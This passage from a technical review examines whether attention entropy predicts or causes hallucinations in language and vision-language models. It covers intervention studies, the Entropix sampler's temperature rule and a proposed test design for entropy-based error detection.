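Zhang and colleagues note that this correlation does not establish a cause, so they lowered the entropy directly. One method gave all the pieces a shared opening text to serve as the attention sink. The other kept only the few pieces that received the most attention. The table shows the second method's accuracy with an 8,000-token context split into 64 pieces.

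| Condition | Classifying from examples | Questions with retrieved documents | Finding planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full attention | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 64 pieces, all kept | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 10 pieces kept | 28.6 | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| Top 5 kept | 36.0 | 48.8 | 14.7 |
| Top 2 kept | 33.0 | 48.5 | 24.9 |
| Top 1 kept | 26.0 | 45.8 | 21.6 |

Narrowing attention helped in every task, but only up to a point. Classifying from examples worked best with five pieces and finding planted items worked best with two, so no single level of attention entropy suits every task. Selecting pieces sometimes lowered entropy below its level with full attention, but with 64 pieces, accuracy remained well below that of full attention. Discarding pieces also removes distracting text, so the gain may come from where attention goes rather than how widely it spreads.

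Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, separated these two factors in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it yes-or-no questions about relations between objects, such as whether a man is blowing out candles. In one condition, they mixed the previous step's attention pattern into the current one. In a control condition, they raised the current weights to a power and rescaled them to match the mixed pattern's entropy, which is equivalent to multiplying the attention scores by a constant. This preserves the ranking of the image patches, and they also kept the total attention to the image the same.

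The unmodified model scored 64.39, where 100 would mean no hallucinated relations. Mixing the current and previous attention patterns equally lowered the score to 47.68, while the control, which had the same entropy as the mix, scored 55.86. Since entropy was equal in these two conditions, the 8-point gap must come from where the model attended, which entropy does not measure.

The control also shows that spread itself matters, since changing only the spread lowered the model's score by 8.5 points. Mixing two patterns usually makes attention flatter, so the control probably flattened it at most steps. But when Gong and colleagues sharpened attention in a separate test, the score also fell, to 56.61. The model may have learned roughly the right spread for this task, so that a large change in either direction would lower its score.

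None of these experiments validates attention entropy as a detector, because they test the effect of changing attention everywhere, while a detector relies on differences that occur naturally between claims. Suppose sharpening attention reduces a model's error rate from 10% to 8%, but in the unmodified model, attention is equally flat in right and wrong answers. Attention entropy would then have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, even though the intervention reduced errors.

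A method that uses attention entropy can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to entropy. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of another layer, chosen by its attention entropy. On TruthfulQA, the original LLaMA-7B ranked the best true answer first for 25.3% of questions. This rose to 34.0% when the method used the layers with the highest attention entropy, and to 33.4% when it used those with the lowest. Because opposite rules helped almost equally, the benefit probably comes from the contrast itself.

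Output entropy can also fall when a model loses the evidence it needs. *SPOT-E* (2026) reports that blurring the most important region of an image often raised a model's output entropy at first, but that entropy could fall again once the blur had erased the evidence. Adjusting a model to keep entropy low could therefore produce confident wrong answers.

### The Entropix sampler

Entropix, an open-source project from 2024, was an early attempt to act on attention entropy while a model generates text. Its developer, xjdr, describes it in *entropix* as a research project and a work in progress. According to *What is entropix doing?* (2024), it aims to make small existing models reason better without retraining, by replacing only the rule that picks the next token. The new rule depends mainly on output entropy and on how much the candidate tokens' surprise values vary.

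In one branch of the code that *Entropix* (2024) reproduces, the sampler multiplies the base temperature, which controls randomness, by 1.3 + 0.2 × attention entropy and caps the result at 1.5. With a base temperature of 0.7, an attention entropy of 1 gives a temperature of 1.05, and an attention entropy of 4 gives 1.47. Unless the code normalises entropy for length, the sampler will choose more randomly as the text grows, even if the model attends in the same way throughout.

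A later project inspired by Entropix, *cybernetic entropy control*, continuously adjusts the sampling settings. Its developer reports a 3% gain in accuracy on the MATH benchmark, but the controller responds to output entropy, so the gain is not evidence for the attention part of Entropix.

### A decisive experiment

Obeso and colleagues have already released the material for a proper test, long answers of up to 2,048 tokens with labels for individual entities. Researchers could run the same models over these answers and record each head's entropy, sink share and H_rest at every token. People would need to check the labels in the test set.

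A model chooses each token using the attention computed at the token before it. If it wrongly writes "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon", it chose "Yangon" using the attention computed at "is". Entropy at "is" could therefore warn of the error before the model makes it, while entropy at "Yangon" could only reflect the error afterwards. Researchers should report the two separately.

Each false detail would need a true counterpart of the same kind at about the same position, such as a true date to match a false date when both first appear near token 300. Prompts should also be of similar length, so that the choice between raw and normalised entropy makes no difference.

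Researchers need to choose which attention heads to use before the final test. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and even if none of them could distinguish false details from true ones, the best-scoring head would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance on 50 false and 50 true details. With 500 of each, it would reach about 0.56. Researchers could choose heads using one set of answers and test them on another, keeping all the details from each answer in the same set.

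Researchers could test premise 4 by training one classifier on position, the length of the detail, output entropy and the score of a hidden-state probe, and a second on the same inputs plus attention entropy. Both should receive position in several forms, including its logarithm and inverse, because the linear control in the image study by Raghu and Pandev could not remove a curved relationship. The test should measure how many more false details the second classifier catches at the same false-alarm rate. If the sink share alone produces the same gain, the spread of the remaining attention does not improve detection.

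Researchers would also need to test the signal on new subjects and new models. They could train a classifier on biographies, then test it on legal and medical answers without changing its threshold, since users will not have the labels needed to reset it. Attention heads with the same number in different models need not do the same thing, so researchers would have to specify in advance how to find suitable heads in a new model, for example by their behaviour on a few standard texts.

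The last step is an intervention. Starting just before a labelled detail, the researchers would have the model continue the same text many times, multiplying the attention scores in the chosen heads by factors such as 0.8, 1 and 1.25. They would keep the sink's share of attention fixed and apply the same change to randomly chosen heads as a control. If flat attention causes errors, the smallest factor should produce the most false details. They would also have to count the details the model gives, because it can avoid false dates by leaving dates out.

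The detection and intervention results could disagree. If attention is flatter before false details but sharpening it does not change the error rate, attention entropy would still be useful as a warning. If sharpening reduces errors but entropy is the same for true and false details, sharpening might help to repair models, but entropy could not show a reader which claims to doubt.
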